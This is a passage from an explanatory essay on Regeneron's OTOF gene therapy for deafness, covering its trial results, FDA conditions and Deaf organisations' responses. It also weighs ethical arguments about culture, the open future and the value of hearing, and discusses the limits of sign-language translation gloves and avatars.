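| 80% met the endpoint | 16 of 20 | Week 24 | 70 decibels or better |
| 42% reached normal hearing | 5 of 12 | Week 48 | 25 decibels or better |

The first figure, reported in BioSpace's *FDA approval of Regeneron’s hearing loss gene therapy breaks barriers*, is the oldest and is based on the loosest standard. *Restoration, Not Bypass*, a review of the treatment, reports that 75% of the earlier group met the formal endpoint.

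The other two figures appear side by side in Regeneron's *Otarmeni™ (lunsotogene parvec-cwha) Approved by FDA as First and Only Gene Therapy* (2026), but they are shares of different groups, because only 12 of the 20 children had reached their 48-week test. Of those 12, 5 (42%) had normal hearing. At week 24, when all 20 were counted, 3 (15%) did. Some children clearly kept improving, since the number with normal hearing rose from 3 to 5 even though fewer children were tested. With only 12 children, the 95% confidence interval around 42% runs from about 15% to 72%.

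The endpoint is also modest. A child who hears nothing quieter than 65 decibels meets it, though audiologists would usually call her hearing loss moderately severe. For children treated in both ears, the researchers counted the better ear. One child's treatment failed, and surgeons put a cochlear implant in the same ear about eight months later.

A separate trial makes it less likely that CHORD's results were a fluke. *Comorbid Auditory and Visual Dysfunction* describes a 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues in which 38 of 42 people, aged from under 1 to 32, recovered some hearing after a similar therapy. Like CHORD, the study had no control group, and follow-up lasted up to two and a half years. Nobody yet knows how long the benefit lasts beyond that, or whether a second dose would be possible if it faded.

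The FDA recognized that a hearing threshold is a proxy measure. Liang calls it reasonably likely to predict better speech and quality of life, and the approval may depend on Regeneron confirming this. The company must report by August 2030 on at least 30 children followed for two years, comparing them with untreated patients. Nobody has yet studied the treated children's later quality of life, which was also true of children with implants in 1991.

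The known side effects were mostly mild and temporary, such as ear infections, vomiting and dizziness. The long-term risks are harder to judge from 24 children. In a monkey study described in Regeneron's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026), 7 of 13 treated animals had permanent damage in the cochlea, but so did 2 of 6 that had the same surgery without the gene. The surgery itself therefore probably causes some of the harm. No child in CHORD developed cancer, but Regeneron has agreed to monitor at least 50 patients for it for ten years because of emerging data on related viruses.

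### Why parents now have to choose earlier

An ear that already has a cochlear implant is ineligible for Otarmeni, but an ear treated with Otarmeni can still receive an implant, as the child whose treatment failed shows. A family that would accept either treatment therefore has a reason to try the gene therapy first, and needs a genetic diagnosis before any implant surgery. The FDA now allows one model of implant from seven months of age. Parents who want the earliest surgery have about half a year after the birth to arrange the test, understand the result and choose between the two operations, many of them without having met a deaf adult.

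Some families split the risk between the child's ears, with an established device in one and a chance of natural hearing in the other. Of the 20 children in the main CHORD analysis, five already had an implant in the ear not given gene therapy, and two received one during the same operation.

Trying the gene therapy first also takes time. At 24 weeks, 11 of the 20 children still could not hear soft conversation, and the child whose treatment failed had lost most of a year. The argument for signing from the start, to guard against language deprivation, applies to these children too. That argument would fail only for a child who hears well soon after an early treatment, and nobody can predict which children will.

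A teenager who wishes her parents had refused Otarmeni also has no way to switch the gene therapy off, whereas she could stop wearing an implant she disliked.

### What each group asked for

The National Association of the Deaf replied two weeks after the approval in *Standing Our Ground* (2026). It accepted gene therapy for serious and life-threatening conditions but said it "firmly opposes its use to alter hearing status or eliminate Deaf identity". The association objects to the goal, a position much closer to its 1991 paper than to its 2000 statement. It also compared the targeting of Deaf traits with historical eugenics.

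The association's demands are milder than its principles. Unlike in 1991, it did not ask the FDA to withdraw its approval or hospitals to refuse the surgery. It wants Deaf leaders, scholars and bioethicists involved in every phase of genetic research and policy, and it wants families to hear about Deaf life and signed languages as well as medicine. It also wants public and private funders to spend their money on language access, education and inclusion instead of "the biological removal of a linguistic minority". If funders agreed, research on new therapies for deafness would largely stop, though Otarmeni would stay on the market.

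The association's position is weakest on choice. It calls informed choice essential and argues, plausibly, that families often hear only a medical account. But some parents will meet Deaf adults, learn about signing and still want the therapy. The association's 2026 principles don't say whether it would respect that decision, though in 2000 it said it respected such a decision about implants.

Gallaudet University responded the day after the approval, through a think tank that includes a geneticist, a philosopher and a historian. The group expected some Deaf people to welcome the therapy and others to feel concern, grief or resistance, and it called all these reactions legitimate. It insisted that people decide with full information and without coercion, but it did not oppose the treatment.

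Gallaudet University's president announced a formal position on 10 November in *President Cordano Shares Gallaudet's Position on Gene Editing* (Cordano, 2026). According to the accompanying page, *Human Diversity & Our Shared Future*, Gallaudet is not against the technology and respects every family's right to choose, but holds that Deaf people must shape and lead decisions about their future. These commitments are compatible as long as families decide about their own children while Deaf people lead on research priorities, counselling and regulation. They would conflict if a Deaf-led funding body turned down a therapy that many families wanted.

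The request that came closest to asking for a halt was made in Britain in May 2024, when newspapers reported that a toddler called Opal Sandy could hear after a gene therapy trial. The British Deaf Association called for a detailed discussion of such treatments, with the Deaf community at its centre, before anyone approved them for widespread use. It devoted much of its statement to the lack of government funding for families to learn to sign with a deaf child, and said children had a right to both signed and spoken language. A government could provide that funding without restricting gene therapy. In *Medical advancements in genetics and interventions to prevent or reduce hearing loss* (2024), another British charity, the National Deaf Children's Society, put the emphasis on families and recognised their right to use these treatments.

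Hands & Voices, an American organisation led by parents, asks for balanced information and takes no side on the treatment. A week before the approval, it published guides that set out reasons for and against genetic testing, with contributions from deaf and hard-of-hearing people (Hands & Voices, 2026). Its director said its role was "not to steer" families. Lilly and Sensorion, which have both developed gene therapies for deafness, paid for the project. Hands & Voices says they had no influence on the content, and there is no evidence that they did. But a genetic test is the first step towards buying such a therapy, so even a neutral guide benefits the sponsors.

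The families who chose treatment have mostly spoken through the press. In CBS News' *Toddler born deaf can hear after gene therapy trial breakthrough*, Opal Sandy's parents said that seeing her hear was "absolutely mind-blowing". A deaf parent writing in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) called deafness "an overwhelmingly positive part of my life" and said it had made the writer a better problem solver. Neither account is much evidence of how common such feelings are. Parents who enrol a child in a trial already want her to hear, and most of the treated children are too young to give a view. Gallaudet plans a nationwide survey on gene therapy and Deaf lives, but as of November it had not announced a date.

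### Which objections a better treatment answers

Doubt about the therapy's benefit has largely gone, at least for OTOF. When Gallaudet University held a public panel on the subject in April 2024, it could cite reports that eight children had regained some hearing. Two years later, several children in CHORD had normal hearing. Further follow-up can settle the remaining doubts about durability and long-term safety.

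The complaint about procedure has become stronger. In 1990 the FDA at least had an advisory panel, though it left out deaf organisations. In 2026 it did not convene one because, according to Liang, the application raised no unresolved scientific or regulatory questions that would benefit from it. The drug's good results contributed to this. The FDA says it granted a faster review after seeing them, and it approved the drug four months after Regeneron completed its application. Clinical guidance shows a similar pattern. The *International expert consensus on gene therapy for hereditary hearing loss* drew on 46 experts from ear medicine, genetics, audiology, gene therapy and hearing rehabilitation, who agreed on 12 statements about selecting patients and one about ethical review.

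The objection about minorities also gets stronger the more successful the treatment is, because a child who hears normally has less reason to join a signing community. Otarmeni alone will hardly change the size of that community. The larger worry is the treatments that follow it. In The Daily Moth's *New type of gene therapy could be “gateway” to treat deafness*, an academic named Mirus asked, "Otoferlin is first and then what's next?"

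The next target is GJB2, the most common genetic cause of deafness in North America and Europe. In June 2026 Sensorion dropped its own OTOF therapy for a different one. Jensen (2026), in *Sensorion, citing Regeneron competition, shifts focus to a different hearing loss therapy*, attributes the decision to Regeneron's lead. According to Gallaudet University, the first child received treatment in a GJB2 trial in August. The Hearing Review's *Sensorion Receives French Regulatory Approval to Initiate HearConnex Gene Therapy Trial* (2026) reports that French regulators have authorised another GJB2 trial, in which Sensorion hopes to treat its first patient in early 2027.

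These trials may fail, since success with one gene does not guarantee success with another, but they already complicate the choice for parents of a baby with GJB2 deafness. If a future therapy also excludes ears with implants, getting an implant now could make the child ineligible. However, waiting for a therapy that may never arrive would use up the years in which a child learns language most easily.

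## Should hearing be the goal for a deaf child? The arguments

Parents who wonder whether to wait for a GJB2 therapy want to know how best to give their child hearing. Deaf critics question whether hearing should be the goal, which no trial can determine. In *Defending Deaf Culture*, Sparrow (2005) isolates this question by imagining a "bionic ear" that gives perfect hearing to everyone who uses it.

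### Whether a culture has a claim on deaf children

Harlan Lane, the psychologist who led the drafting of the National Association of the Deaf's 1991 paper, gave the fullest version of the argument from culture. Step by step, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People who grow up deaf and sign are a linguistic minority.
2. A society should not alter a child's body to move her from a minority into the majority, even if life in the majority is easier.
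3. A deaf child belongs to the signing minority, whoever her parents are.
4. So surgeons should not operate on a deaf child to make her hear.

Lane (1995) supports the first step in *Constructions of Deafness* by pointing out that societies have changed how they classify problems. Homosexuality was treated first as a sin, then as an illness, and then as the mark of a minority with rights. He says Deaf Americans live much as other minorities do, and about 90% of those who marry choose a Deaf partner. When he asked signers for examples of the ASL sign closest in meaning to "disability", they named blind people and people in wheelchairs, but never deaf people. He adds that surgeons, audiologists and special teachers earn their living from the view that deafness is a disability. This financial interest is a reason to check their claims, but it does not refute them. Lane also concedes that organisations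 on both sides compete to "own" deaf children and depend on winning.

Sparrow's *Implants and ethnocide* illustrates the intuitive force of the second step with the Babel fish, a creature from Douglas Adams's comic novels that translates any language in the wearer's ear. Suppose a government gives one to every child in a minority it once punished for using its own language. The children do better at school and find better jobs. They can still learn their parents' language, but fewer use it as adults or teach it to their own children, and within two generations the community has shrunk badly. Sparrow calls the likely outcome ethnocide, the destruction of a people's culture. No child is worse off, yet many readers will feel that the government has done something wrong. Sparrow is reconstructing the Deaf critics' argument and does not claim to speak for them.

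He also lists ways the comparison is imperfect. Implants work much worse than the fish. Deafness may be a malfunction of the ear as well as a mark of membership. Most deaf children have hearing parents, whereas the children in the story were born into the minority.

The poor performance of implants helps the critics for as long as it lasts. Sparrow replies to the malfunction argument that anyone who wants to correct a malfunction has to explain why it matters. If the explanation is that it reduces well-being or opportunity, the critics can dispute that. The fact about parents is a bigger problem for the critics because it undermines the third step of their argument. Lane defends that step by arguing that a deaf child's first language has to be visual, since she cannot pick up her parents' speech. A bionic ear would let her do so, and Sparrow accepts that she would then be no more a potential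 member of Deaf culture than any other child. A more effective treatment therefore gives the Deaf community more reason to object, but it also weakens the community's claim on the children who would receive it.

The philosopher Neil Levy draws the conclusion that Lane resists. In *Reconsidering Cochlear Implants* (2002), he argues that a ban on implants would fall mainly on hearing families, who owe Deaf culture only what everyone owes any culture, and that nobody may ask them to sacrifice their child's interests for it. In *Must Publicly Funded Research Be Culturally Neutral?* (2007), he adds that parents have a greater claim than anyone else, though not an absolute one, to decide which culture their child grows up in. This reply does not defeat Lane's argument in one case, that of a deaf child with Deaf parents. She is born into the minority in the ordinary way, and pressing her parents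 to accept an implant does resemble the Babel fish policy.

Levy also finds a tension in the Deaf position. Its advocates say that society causes the disadvantages of deafness and could remove them. But he thinks the only measures that could do so would also end Deaf culture. His example is Martha's Vineyard, where hearing islanders signed too. That conclusion may be hasty, because a minority can keep its own clubs and stories, and keep marrying within the group, after its neighbours have learned its language, though it would need these things less.

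Another charge of inconsistency is weaker. Balkany, Hodges and Goodman, who defend implants, complain in *Ethics of cochlear implantation in young children* that Deaf leaders call implants useless and also call them genocidal because they will eliminate deafness. These claims are consistent if the first is about the device as it was in the 1990s and the second about what it may become. Lane is harder to defend on this point, since he also wrote that ASL was unlikely ever to die out.

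Sparrow uses the argument from culture to oppose public funding for research on a bionic ear. He does not think it can stop hearing parents from using a device that already exists. He argues that most hearing parents would use the device and Deaf culture would eventually disappear, while hearing culture faces no comparable threat if nobody builds it. A government that is supposed to be neutral between its citizens' cultures therefore has a reason not to fund the research. He calls this a prima facie case, meaning one that other considerations could outweigh.

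Levy answers that if passing on one's culture matters so much, the state needs a very good reason to deny hearing parents the means to do so. Sparrow had anticipated this objection, and argues that parents have a strong claim that the state should not take a treatment away from them, but a weaker claim that it should develop a new one. This is a fair answer about what parents are owed, but it leaves out the child's interests. Governments fund paediatric research mainly because they expect it to benefit children, and if hearing would make a deaf child's life go much better, neutrality between cultures looks like a poor reason to withhold funding. The funding argument therefore depends on what hearing is worth to the child.

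### The child's right to an open future

One way to answer is to count the options the child will have when she grows up. Joel Feinberg introduced the idea in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). A small child cannot yet use some rights, such as the right to choose a religion or a career. Adults hold these rights in trust for her, and can violate them in advance by removing the options before she is old enough to choose. Feinberg's central example was Amish parents who wanted to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade.

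Davis (1997), in *Genetic Dilemmas and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, applied this idea to deaf parents who ask geneticists to help them have deaf children. She argued that the conflict is between the parents' freedom and the child's future freedom, rather than the child's welfare, so her case doesn't require claiming that deaf people are unhappy. In her view, parents may not choose deafness for a child because it would close off a large share of the child's options as an adult, leaving far fewer possible partners, jobs and people to talk to. In a reply to Lane and his colleague Michael Grodin, Davis added that people raised Amish or strictly Orthodox can leave as adults, and that a good number do.

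This argument applies to parents who refuse an implant only if leaving a child deaf closes off her options in the same way as arranging for her to be deaf. Many people accept that it does when the treatment is safe and effective, but this is less obvious when the treatment is an operation with unpredictable results.

The main difficulty is measuring how much an upbringing narrows a child's future. Levy points out in *Deafness, culture, and choice* (2002) that every upbringing closes options, and that a child given no values would have no basis for choosing. He can find no precise line between shaping a child and trapping her, which leaves room for judgement, and his own changed. In 2002 he thought the disadvantages of deafness relatively mild, and asked for compassion towards a deaf couple who had sought a deaf sperm donor. By 2007 he held that Deafness narrows a child's future too much for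 parents to have the right to choose it. He cited Deaf people's poor scores on socioeconomic measures, but discrimination accounts for some of that, as his earlier article allowed. Tubig (2023), in *Is a deaf future an "Open" future?*, rejects the premise that deafness narrows a child's future and traces it to negative presumptions about what it is like to be deaf.

Supporters of signing also reply that a deaf child's right to an open future includes learning to sign. Levy himself says that the hearing child of deaf parents may have the most open future of anyone, because she grows up a full member of two cultures. By the same reasoning, a deaf child with an implant and no sign language has lost options too. Bowman-Smart, Gyngell and colleagues argue in *The moral case for sign language education* (2019) that an early implant does keep more options open, since it is easier to give one up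 later than to start late. But a teenager who has never learned to sign cannot easily join a signing community. She may have good reasons to want to, such as pain from the device or poor hearing with it, and involvement with the Deaf community is good for deaf people's mental health. They would therefore teach sign language to all children at school. At the time, 4% of public schools in the state of Victoria taught Auslan, the Australian sign language.

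A parent who justifies an implant by appealing to the child's open future has also accepted a reason to learn to sign. Teresa Blankmeyer Burke, a deaf bioethicist at Gallaudet University, would put the duty more strongly. She told Pacific Standard, for its article *When Deafness Is Medicalized*, that language deprivation is a serious moral harm and that living with only partial access to language is also harmful.

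Sparrow was sceptical that a child could have both. He thought parents who had put years of effort into an implant would have little left for signing, and that a person with two cultures might be a full member of neither. The first point was a prediction, and later studies of children learning both languages give little support to the fear that signs crowd out speech. The second depends on what he calls a communitarian view of culture. On the liberal view, which he takes from Will Kymlicka, a culture is valuable because it gives people self-respect and a range of choices, so a larger culture will usually be better for a child. On the communitarian view, the number of choices matters little, because people want valuable choices and learn from their own culture which ones are valuable. A Deaf woman who does not value the opportunities of hearing life will not think her daughter deprived by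 missing them, and Sparrow says that as a hearing person he is in no position to tell her she is wrong.

This explains why the two sides talk past each other, but it is an odd basis for deciding about a baby, who does not yet share anyone's values. Her mother may be right about what her own life needed but wrong about what her daughter's will need. If nobody knows what the daughter will care about, that is a reason to leave her more options, including some her mother would never have used.

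### Whether deafness makes a life go worse

Davis tried to argue without judging whether deaf lives go worse, but other philosophers have addressed that question directly. In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes defends the mere-difference view of physical disability, which holds that being disabled does not by itself make a person worse off. She allows that missing music may be a real loss for a deaf person. But a trait can be bad for someone in one respect without making her life worse overall, as being unable to become pregnant is for men. Deaf people may also have things that hearing people lack, such as a visual first language and ease in noisy places. Barnes accepts that disabled people are often worse off in fact, but she denies that disability itself would make them worse off in a society that did not mistreat them.

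Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu reject this. Their welfarist account, published in 2009, defines a disability as a stable physical or psychological trait that significantly lowers a person's well-being in her circumstances, not counting any harm due to other people's prejudice. The definition uses no fixed list of disabilities or standard of normal functioning, so the same trait can be a disability in one place and harmless in another. Savulescu thinks deafness is usually a disability. A deaf person cannot hear a warning shout, for example, and prejudice doesn't cause that. He has argued that leaving a profoundly deaf child without an implant amounts to neglect. He has also argued, with Bowman-Smart, that every child should learn to sign, so someone can consider deafness a disability and still value sign language.

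Part of this disagreement is about whether to attribute a harm to deafness or to how society treats deaf people. Suppose a cinema has no captions because they cost money and few customers ask for them. Kahane and Savulescu exclude only harm from prejudice, so they would probably attribute the missed film to deafness. Barnes could count it as mistreatment, since the cinema was built for hearing people. They could agree on every fact and still attribute the harm differently. The distinction matters less to parents than to philosophers, because the child will encounter the uncaptioned cinema either way.

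Cooper (2007), in *Can it be a good thing to be deaf?*, examines the claimed advantages and disadvantages one at a time and concludes that being deaf is plausibly good for some deaf people and not for others. This seems right, but it is awkward for any policy that treats all deaf babies alike, since nobody can tell which group a particular baby will belong to.

The standard objection to Barnes concerns causing disability:

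1. If deafness were a mere difference, deafening a hearing baby would not be seriously wrong.
2. Deafening a hearing baby is seriously wrong.
3. So deafness is not a mere difference.

In *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability* (2014), Barnes denies the first premise. She argues that it is wrong to make major changes to people's bodies without their consent, even when the change is neutral on balance. An adult who suddenly became deaf would also face a hard transition, since she would have to learn a new language and perhaps a new job. A Deaf adult who woke up hearing would face a hard transition too. A baby has hardly any transition to make, but Barnes thinks it is still wrong to interfere with her in a way that will shape her whole life unless there is a good reason. Choosing between embryos interferes with nobody's body, and Barnes accepts that selecting a deaf one need not be wrong.

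If, as Barnes replies, deafening a hearing baby is wrong because it is unjustified interference, the same principle counts against giving hearing to a deaf baby. On the mere-difference view the two acts are morally equivalent, other things being equal, but in practice other things rarely are. Hearing parents can say that an implant may let their daughter share the family's language, or spare her barriers that will not be removed in her lifetime, and neither reason assumes that deafness is bad in itself. Deaf parents who wanted to deafen a hearing child could not give the same reason about language because, as Levy notes, the child would learn to sign from them anyway. Barnes's view therefore allows implants for many children, but not on the grounds of deafness alone.

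Kahane and Savulescu replied in *Disability and Mere Difference* (2016) that considerations of this kind do not explain enough. Most people would disapprove of a parent who changed a baby's eye colour for no reason, because the interference is needless, but they would be far more disturbed by a parent who deafened the baby. The difference suggests that they regard deafness as a loss. Barnes can answer that such intuitions are poor evidence, because people felt just as strongly about homosexuality not long ago. Since the two sides disagree about whether to trust intuitions, the obvious next step is to ask deaf and disabled people.

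### How much weight disabled people's own reports deserve

Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for *The Disability Paradox* (1999) and found that 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. The paradox is the contrast between these answers and the view of outsiders, who expect such lives to be miserable. Lane cites an American survey in which more than eight in ten Deaf adults said they would decline an implant. He also cites a question in the magazine *Deaf Life*, where 87% of the subscribers who answered did not consider themselves handicapped.

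If people are usually the best judges of their own lives, these answers are strong evidence that a disabled life can be a good one. They are weaker evidence for the mere-difference view, because a good life might still have been better with hearing. Albrecht and Devlieger also studied disability in general, and almost half of their respondents did not report a good life. Lane's figures have problems too, since readers of a Deaf magazine are likely to be proud of being Deaf, and people who turned down an implant in 1989 were turning down a crude device as well as the prospect of hearing.

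A more radical doubt is that the reports express adaptive preferences, wishes that people have adjusted to what they can get. Jon Elster made a standard example of the fable in which a fox that cannot reach the grapes decides that they are sour. Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen have worried about women who accept poor treatment because they have never been offered anything better. On this view, Deaf adults say they do not want to hear because hearing was never available to them. A doctor or legislator who accepts this explanation may give their answer less weight.

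In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), Barnes responds that this explanation would discredit too many preferences, because everyone adjusts to their circumstances. A gay man in a hostile town may come to value being gay, and few people now think his contentment is a symptom. To treat the Deaf woman's contentment differently, a critic has to assume that deafness is worse for her than hearing, which is what her testimony was supposed to help decide. The same explanation could be used to dismiss what any minority says about itself, and what the majority says too, since hearing people have also come to value the only condition they know.

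Barnes does not deny that some preferences are adaptive in the damaging sense. But to show that a particular preference is, a critic needs evidence that does not assume the conclusion. For example, the person might have false beliefs about the alternative, or the preference might vanish as soon as the alternative became available. Many Deaf adults do well on the first test, since they have spent their lives among hearing people and know a great deal about how hearing people live. The evidence on the second is mixed. Some Deaf adults say they would refuse hearing even if it were possible, but Bowman-Smart and colleagues report that many culturally Deaf parents now choose implants for their children and also sign with them. Those parents may have changed their minds as the devices improved, or given in to pressure, but their choice does not show that they think less of their own lives.

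### Choices that nobody can value beforehand

Hardly anyone can directly compare growing up deaf with growing up hearing, because very few people have done both. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul turns this into a general problem about rational choice. Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned any other way, and also change what she cares about. Paul's main examples include becoming a parent and gaining a new sense.

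The usual advice for choosing under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. For a deaf baby, if *p* is the chance that an implant works well, the comparison would be:

- Implant: *p* × V(hears well) + (1 − *p*) × V(hears poorly)
- No implant: V(grows up deaf and signing)

Clinical studies help to estimate *p*, but they cannot supply the values, and in Paul's view people cannot assign them by imagining a kind of experience they have never had. A hearing father does not know what it is like to grow up deaf, and a Deaf mother does not know what it is like to grow up hearing, so neither should be very confident about which is better. A person who lost her hearing at forty cannot settle the question either, because she knows what it is like to lose hearing, not what it is like to grow up deaf.

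Waiting to ask the child does not help either. Teenagers with implants generally view them positively, according to Bowman-Smart and colleagues, and many Deaf adults are glad that they are Deaf. If people tend to grow up approving of whichever upbringing they had, their approval is weak evidence that it was the better choice.

Critics of Paul reply that people can use evidence where imagination fails. Richard Pettigrew proposes treating an unknown value like any other unknown, by assigning probabilities to what it might turn out to be. Someone who has never been deaf can read what many deaf people say about it. Paul worries that a person who chooses her own future this way relies on averages from strangers and ignores her own point of view. That worry is weaker when parents choose for a baby, who has no settled point of view. Other people's testimony is probably the best guide parents have.

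Parents may need help to take it in. DesGeorges (2016), in *Avoiding Assumptions*, describes how the parents of Lizzy, a deaf seven-month-old, went to a workshop where many of the audience were signing. Lizzy's mother first felt grief. She assumed that the person signing on stage was interpreting for the woman speaking, then realised that the signer was giving the talk and the speaker was interpreting it. For the first time, she and her husband could picture a world in which deaf people did well. She still did not know what it is like to be deaf, so Paul's problem remained, but she had lost a false belief that would have distorted any value she assigned.

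Parents can also act sensibly without settling the question of values, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose hearing well scores 100, hearing poorly with no full language scores 0, and *p*, the chance that the child hears well with the implant, is 80%. The implant is then worth 80. A hearing father who puts growing up deaf and signing at 50 will accept it, and a Deaf mother who puts it at 95 will refuse. If the family signs from the start, a child who hears poorly still has a language, and her outcome might be worth 70 instead of 0. The implant plus signing is then worth 94, which makes the father's choice easier and leaves the mother's figure only one point higher. Both parents can see why signing is worth having, because it guards against an outcome that Deaf and hearing people agree is a disaster. Sparrow makes the same point about a child left without a secure place in either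 culture.

### Refusal by an adult, a parent and an organisation

A Deaf adult needs almost none of these arguments to justify refusing an implant. It is her body, and she may refuse even if Barnes is wrong about disability and her preference is as adaptive as the fox's. Sparrow thinks that if she would refuse hearing because Deaf life offers more that is worth having, she should also think deaf children are better off without it. But an adult has a language, friends and perhaps a marriage that hearing might disrupt, and a baby has none of these yet. Her refusal may rest entirely on what she would have to give up, in which case it doesn't imply that a baby is better off without hearing.

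A parent's refusal is harder to defend because the child bears the consequences. The bioethicist Lynn Gillam describes a "zone of parental discretion", within which parents may make choices that are less than the best, provided they do not seriously harm the child. Whether refusing an implant falls within this zone depends a good deal on the family. Deaf parents who sign fluently give their baby a full language from birth, but hearing parents who refuse the implant and do not learn to sign may leave their child without one. Sparrow would let Deaf parents turn down even a perfect bionic ear, while Levy's later view is that the child's right to an open future overrides their refusal.

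Ouellette's *Hearing the Deaf* discusses Lee Larson, a deaf mother in Michigan with two deaf sons. In 2002 a judge declined to order cochlear implants for the boys against her wishes. There was a practical reason for restraint as well as a moral one, because an implant does little good without years of training that depend on the parents' commitment. That reason would weaken if a treatment restored normal hearing with much less effort from the family, and courts might then be less willing to respect such refusals.

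An organisation has neither an adult's right to refuse treatment nor a parent's discretion to decide for a child. The National Association of the Deaf therefore cannot decline surgery for a child who is not a member, on behalf of parents who never asked it to act for them. It can speak for its members where their shared interests are at stake, for instance over the future of signing schools or what counsellors tell new parents about deaf lives. But Lane acknowledges that adults who lose their hearing through illness or age are not part of Deaf culture, so the association can hardly object to altering hearing status in their name.

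Its 2026 demand that funders move money from gene therapy to language access lies between these cases. Nobody would be refusing treatment for a particular child, and the members have a stake in whether their community survives, the interest that Sparrow's argument about public funding is meant to protect. But most families who would go without the treatment are hearing, and many have not yet had the child the decision would affect.

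## AI that translates sign language

Deaf signers have been suspicious of sign language translation technology for decades, although it doesn't aim to make a deaf child hear, as implants and gene therapy do. The software works with the language she already uses, and an adult who dislikes it can delete it. *Reimagining Sign Language Technologies* (Tang and Piper, 2026) mentions a prominent online deaf community that bans all posts proposing inventions to "help" deaf people, largely because the inventors rarely understand them.

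Some of the suspicion of sign language translation software came from products that did not work. The rest is about whom the software serves and what governments might use it to replace, so more accurate translation would not remove it.

### What the software has to do

Sign-to-text software turns video of someone signing into a sentence in English or another written language. Text-to-sign software turns written or spoken words into signing, usually performed by an avatar, an animated figure on a screen. Avatars can be useful even when captions are available, because written English is a second language for many signers, and some read it with difficulty after language deprivation in childhood. A live conversation between a signer and a speaker needs translation in both directions, with no time to check it.

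Translating between a sign language and English, in either direction, requires more than matching signs to words, because a sign language has its own grammar. Linguists often write signs as glosses, which are words in capitals that each stand for one sign. Tang and Piper give the example "NAME YOU ?", which means "What is your name?" A program that recognised every sign perfectly and printed the glosses would still need to translate them into English.

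The hands carry only part of the meaning in sign language. In ASL, raised eyebrows can turn a statement into a yes-or-no question, and a headshake can negate it, while the hands make the same signs. Signers assign people and things to points in the space around them, and can then move a verb such as "give" from one point to another to show who gave and who received. They also use classifiers, handshapes that stand for a type of object, such as a vehicle, and move them to show how it travelled. Much of this happens at the same time, so a program that reads the hands as a string of words loses it.

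Early systems turned video into glosses, then glosses into sentences. As *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (2026) explains, this let researchers reuse methods built for text, but somebody had to label the training videos sign by sign, which is slow and expensive. Newer systems translate video directly into sentences.

Researchers usually grade a translation by how much its wording overlaps with a reference translation, which is a proxy for understanding. *SLU-2K* (2026), which proposes a test based on questions instead, warns that fluent output can lose a crucial fact and that the standard scores are poor at detecting this. For example, if a signer says "Take two of these tablets every day with food" and the program writes "ten" for "two", eight of the nine words still match, so the overlap would be high even though the translation is dangerous.

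### What the gloves measured

Engineers have been trying to build sign-language translators since the 1980s, and gloves were among their best-known attempts. In 2016 two students at the University of Washington won a national prize for SignAloud, a pair of gloves with sensors that recorded hand position and movement. A computer compared the readings with stored signs and spoke the matching English word.

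The gloves could not detect the eyebrows, mouth or shoulders, so even with flawless sensors they could not have distinguished a question from a statement when only the face marked the difference. Tang and Piper list this as a standard criticism. It concerns how the gloves work rather than their goal.

A second criticism is a goal dispute about who should adapt to whom, and it would apply even to gloves that captured the whole grammar. The deaf person has to buy the gloves, carry them and put them on before every conversation. The hearing person only listens, then answers in speech, which the gloves do not translate. Two people passing a phone back and forth could at least both reply. So the gloves mainly spared hearing people the effort of dealing with someone who signs, although their makers presented deaf people as the beneficiaries. *Nothing about us without us* (Atwell, Bragg and colleagues,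 2025) describes a wider habit among hearing researchers of building technology that leaves the deaf person to do the adapting. It reports that many deaf people rejected signing gloves partly because they saw them as a case of audism, the belief that being able to hear makes a person superior.

The rejection was not unanimous. *U.S. Deaf Community Perspectives on Automatic Sign Language Translation* (Tran, Ladner and Bragg, 2023) surveyed 32 American signers and found that six would be comfortable wearing signing gloves, while 29 would use a phone app. Unlike gloves, a phone camera can capture the face and doesn't have to be worn.

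### Avatars and the 2018 statement

Text-to-sign systems reached the public before usable sign-to-text systems. The World Federation of the Deaf (WFD) brings together national deaf organisations from 135 countries, and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters (WASLI) does the same for interpreters. WFD and WASLI (2018) jointly cautioned public authorities against replacing human signers with signing avatars. They were most concerned about information that is live, complex or important to deaf people's lives, such as news broadcasts and emergency announcements.

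The World Association of Sign Language Interpreters (WASLI) and the World Federation of the Deaf accepted avatars for fixed, pre-recorded notices, such as where to queue in a station or check in at a hotel, provided deaf people had advised on the signing and no interaction was needed. This is an early example of a scope limit, a stated restriction on where people may use a system. WASLI's members have jobs to protect, so its arguments need close examination, but the federation, which represents deaf people, signed the same statement.

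Most of the objections in the two federations' statement concern the technology's limits. Avatars could not take account of context and culture, digital dictionaries of signs were incomplete, and an avatar could not understand a reply. The federations wrote that accurate live interpretation was "currently" impossible, but they acknowledged real potential. If engineers fixed these faults, much of the federations' case would no longer apply. Their demand that native signers lead work on their own language would remain, because it concerns control over that work.

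Editors at the W3C, which develops web standards, cited the statement when they drafted advice to avoid animated avatars and use recordings of qualified people instead. Companies kept selling avatars. *Sign Language Avatars*, a critical account of the German market, describes a firm that offered avatar kits to municipalities across the country in the autumn of 2023. A local Deaf initiative attacked the results, and the national deaf association recommended against avatars because the technology was not yet mature. The association was in an awkward position because its spokesperson was involved with a Deaf business that had partnered with the hearing-led firm.

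The German case also shows a problem particular to text-to-sign. A town official who does not sign cannot tell good signing from bad, so she has little to go on except the price and the salesman's claims. According to the same account, an avatar good enough to replace human translation takes almost as much work or costs almost as much, so an official who thinks she is getting the same service for less is probably getting a worse one.

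China's state broadcaster introduced an AI signing presenter for the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, although news was one of the uses that the WFD and WASLI had singled out. Tang and Piper note that China has many varieties of signing and no standardised national sign language, so a single presenter is bound to suit some viewers better than others. They interviewed 13 deaf Chinese people who make online videos, which have become an important source of information for deaf viewers. These creators mix signing, captions, speech and images, and adjust the mixture for both deaf and hearing viewers. A system that translates Chinese sentences into signing would do only part of this work.

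The British Deaf Association judged in 2025 that automatic translation from English into British Sign Language (BSL) seemed to work in narrow settings such as station displays. It expected the uses to widen within a few years, so it increasingly worried about what would happen once the signing was good.

### Objections that accuracy would not answer

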